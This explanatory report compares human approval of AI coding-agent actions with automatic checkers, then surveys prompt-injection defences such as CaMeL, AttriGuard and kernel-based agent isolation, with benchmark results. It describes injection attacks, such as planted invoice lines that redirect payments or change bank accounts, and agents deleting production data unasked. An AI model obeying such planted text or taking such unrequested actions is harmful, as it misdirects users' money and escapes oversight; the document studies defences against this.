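### How well people review actions

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of its automatic checker on the same commands:

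| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the checker caught 89 per cent. The testers also got worse as requests accumulated, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests.

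The testers would have added little as a second check. They refused 15 per cent of the commands that the checker blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. If a dangerous command had needed approval from both, the detection rate would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, and people would have had to review every command the checker allowed.

Developers protecting their own work might be more careful than these testers, who had no real project at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to judge than the vague requests on which Yang and colleagues found much higher miss rates. The study shows that people under these conditions miss obvious dangers, but it does not show how well either side judges less obvious ones.

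In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Users do reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them for approval. Plans may get more attention because they come up less often and are easier to assess. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so nobody reviews individual actions in them.

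#### The comparison in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred without an explicit request from the user in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

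The comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, so the percentages are not rates for all sessions. They could differ partly because the system flags different kinds of sessions in each mode. The grading model may also have made mistakes. Most importantly, users chose their own mode instead of being assigned one at random. Some may have chosen manual approval because they were working on riskier systems, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

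Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. For the banking agent, the evidence supports asking for approval rarely and making each request easy to judge. The software could ask only about payments to accounts not on the supplier list, and show the proposed account beside the one on file.

### CaMeL and other ways to contain untrusted text

CaMeL prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions, so it doesn't have to recognise an injection, as a detector does, or the injection's effects, as a permission checker does. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the design to Google DeepMind.

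CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program. A second model reads the invoice but cannot use any tools. The program might open the file, have the second model extract the account number and amount, and pass them to the payment tool. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks tool calls against any policies the developer has set.

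The planted line cannot add an email or a second payment, because the planning model finished the program before the invoice was opened. The line may still make the second model return the attacker's account number, and the program would then pay the attacker. To prevent this, CaMeL needs a policy on the account number, such as a list of approved suppliers. A fixed rule would need the same list to stop this attack.

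#### What it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models in a system where one agent delegates industrial maintenance tasks to others. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the program could not adapt to what the tools returned. An ordinary agent that can't find a file can search elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planning model anticipated the problem. Developers must also document the format of each tool's output in advance.

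On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. The benefit varied greatly between models. With GPT-4.1 the rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent, while with GPT-5.5 it was already zero without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

All the remaining successful attacks involved a handoff between agents. One agent put text from a tool output into its instructions to another, whose planning model treated the text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending such text through a separate channel that the second agent's planning model cannot read. After this change, no attacks succeeded, and utility on the maintenance tasks fell by another 3.2 points.

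*AttriGuard* compares CaMeL with several other defences on AgentDojo. Two of them have not come up before. PromptArmor asks a general-purpose model to remove injections from tool outputs. AttriGuard runs each step a second time with the tool outputs reworded to sound less like instructions, and blocks a call if nothing equivalent appears in the second run. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

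| Defence | Utility without attack | Static attack success | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | 11 |
| Prompt Guard | 40.2% | 9.6% | 10 |
| PIGuard | 34.8% | 0.9% | 7 |
| PromptArmor | 54.4% | 0.5% | 21 |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0.0% | 32 |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0.0% | 165 |

CaMeL took about fourteen times as long as the agent with no defence. The two classifiers appear to save time because they drop text, which leaves the agent less to read, but some of that text was needed for the task. AttriGuard's result was no longer perfect under adaptive attack. An automated search with up to 200 attempts per case succeeded in 6.6 per cent of 61 cases against AttriGuard and 29.5 per cent against PromptArmor. The adaptive test did not include CaMeL.

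*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) also found that CaMeL had low utility. On newly written cases, attacks succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time with CaMeL and 7.5 per cent with PromptArmor, but utility was 27.5 per cent with CaMeL and 90 per cent with PromptArmor. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about forty cases, so the difference in security may be only two attacks.

Costs are different for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that, on 17 such tasks, CaMeL used about 1.6 times as many input tokens and 35 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent, for a total of $5.40. Fides, another defence that tracks where data came from, cost $76.07. The protected agents had up to five attempts at each task, so these totals overstate the cost of a single attempt.

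A simplified version of CaMeL may lose its protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a gate on shell commands that applied CaMeL's principle without its planning program or second model. The gate barely changed the attack success rate, though this result does not apply to the full design.

#### Invoice agents that never read the email

Some tasks do not need a model to read the untrusted text. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a team of agents that pays suppliers' invoices. A small operating-system kernel restricts which tools and other agents each one can reach. One agent read the incoming email, and others checked invoices, approved them and made payments. Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice with a planted request to change the supplier's bank account. The request reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those it changed the account on file.

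Alhindi replaced the email agent with an ordinary program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. The program does not extract an account number, because the team takes that from the bank's list of payees. In another 40 runs, the planted request reached no agent and no account changed. This works only when the task needs a few predictable fields, so it would not help an agent that has to summarise a customer's letter.

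In a separate test on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the agent, Alhindi used the kernel to give each agent only the tools its task required. The attack success rate fell from 48 to 7 per cent. Utility without an attack fell from 68 to 58 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Alhindi chose the tools from the benchmark's solutions, a more precise selection than a developer could usually make. All the attacks that still succeeded used tools that the user's task needed, and about half of them sent money to the attacker.
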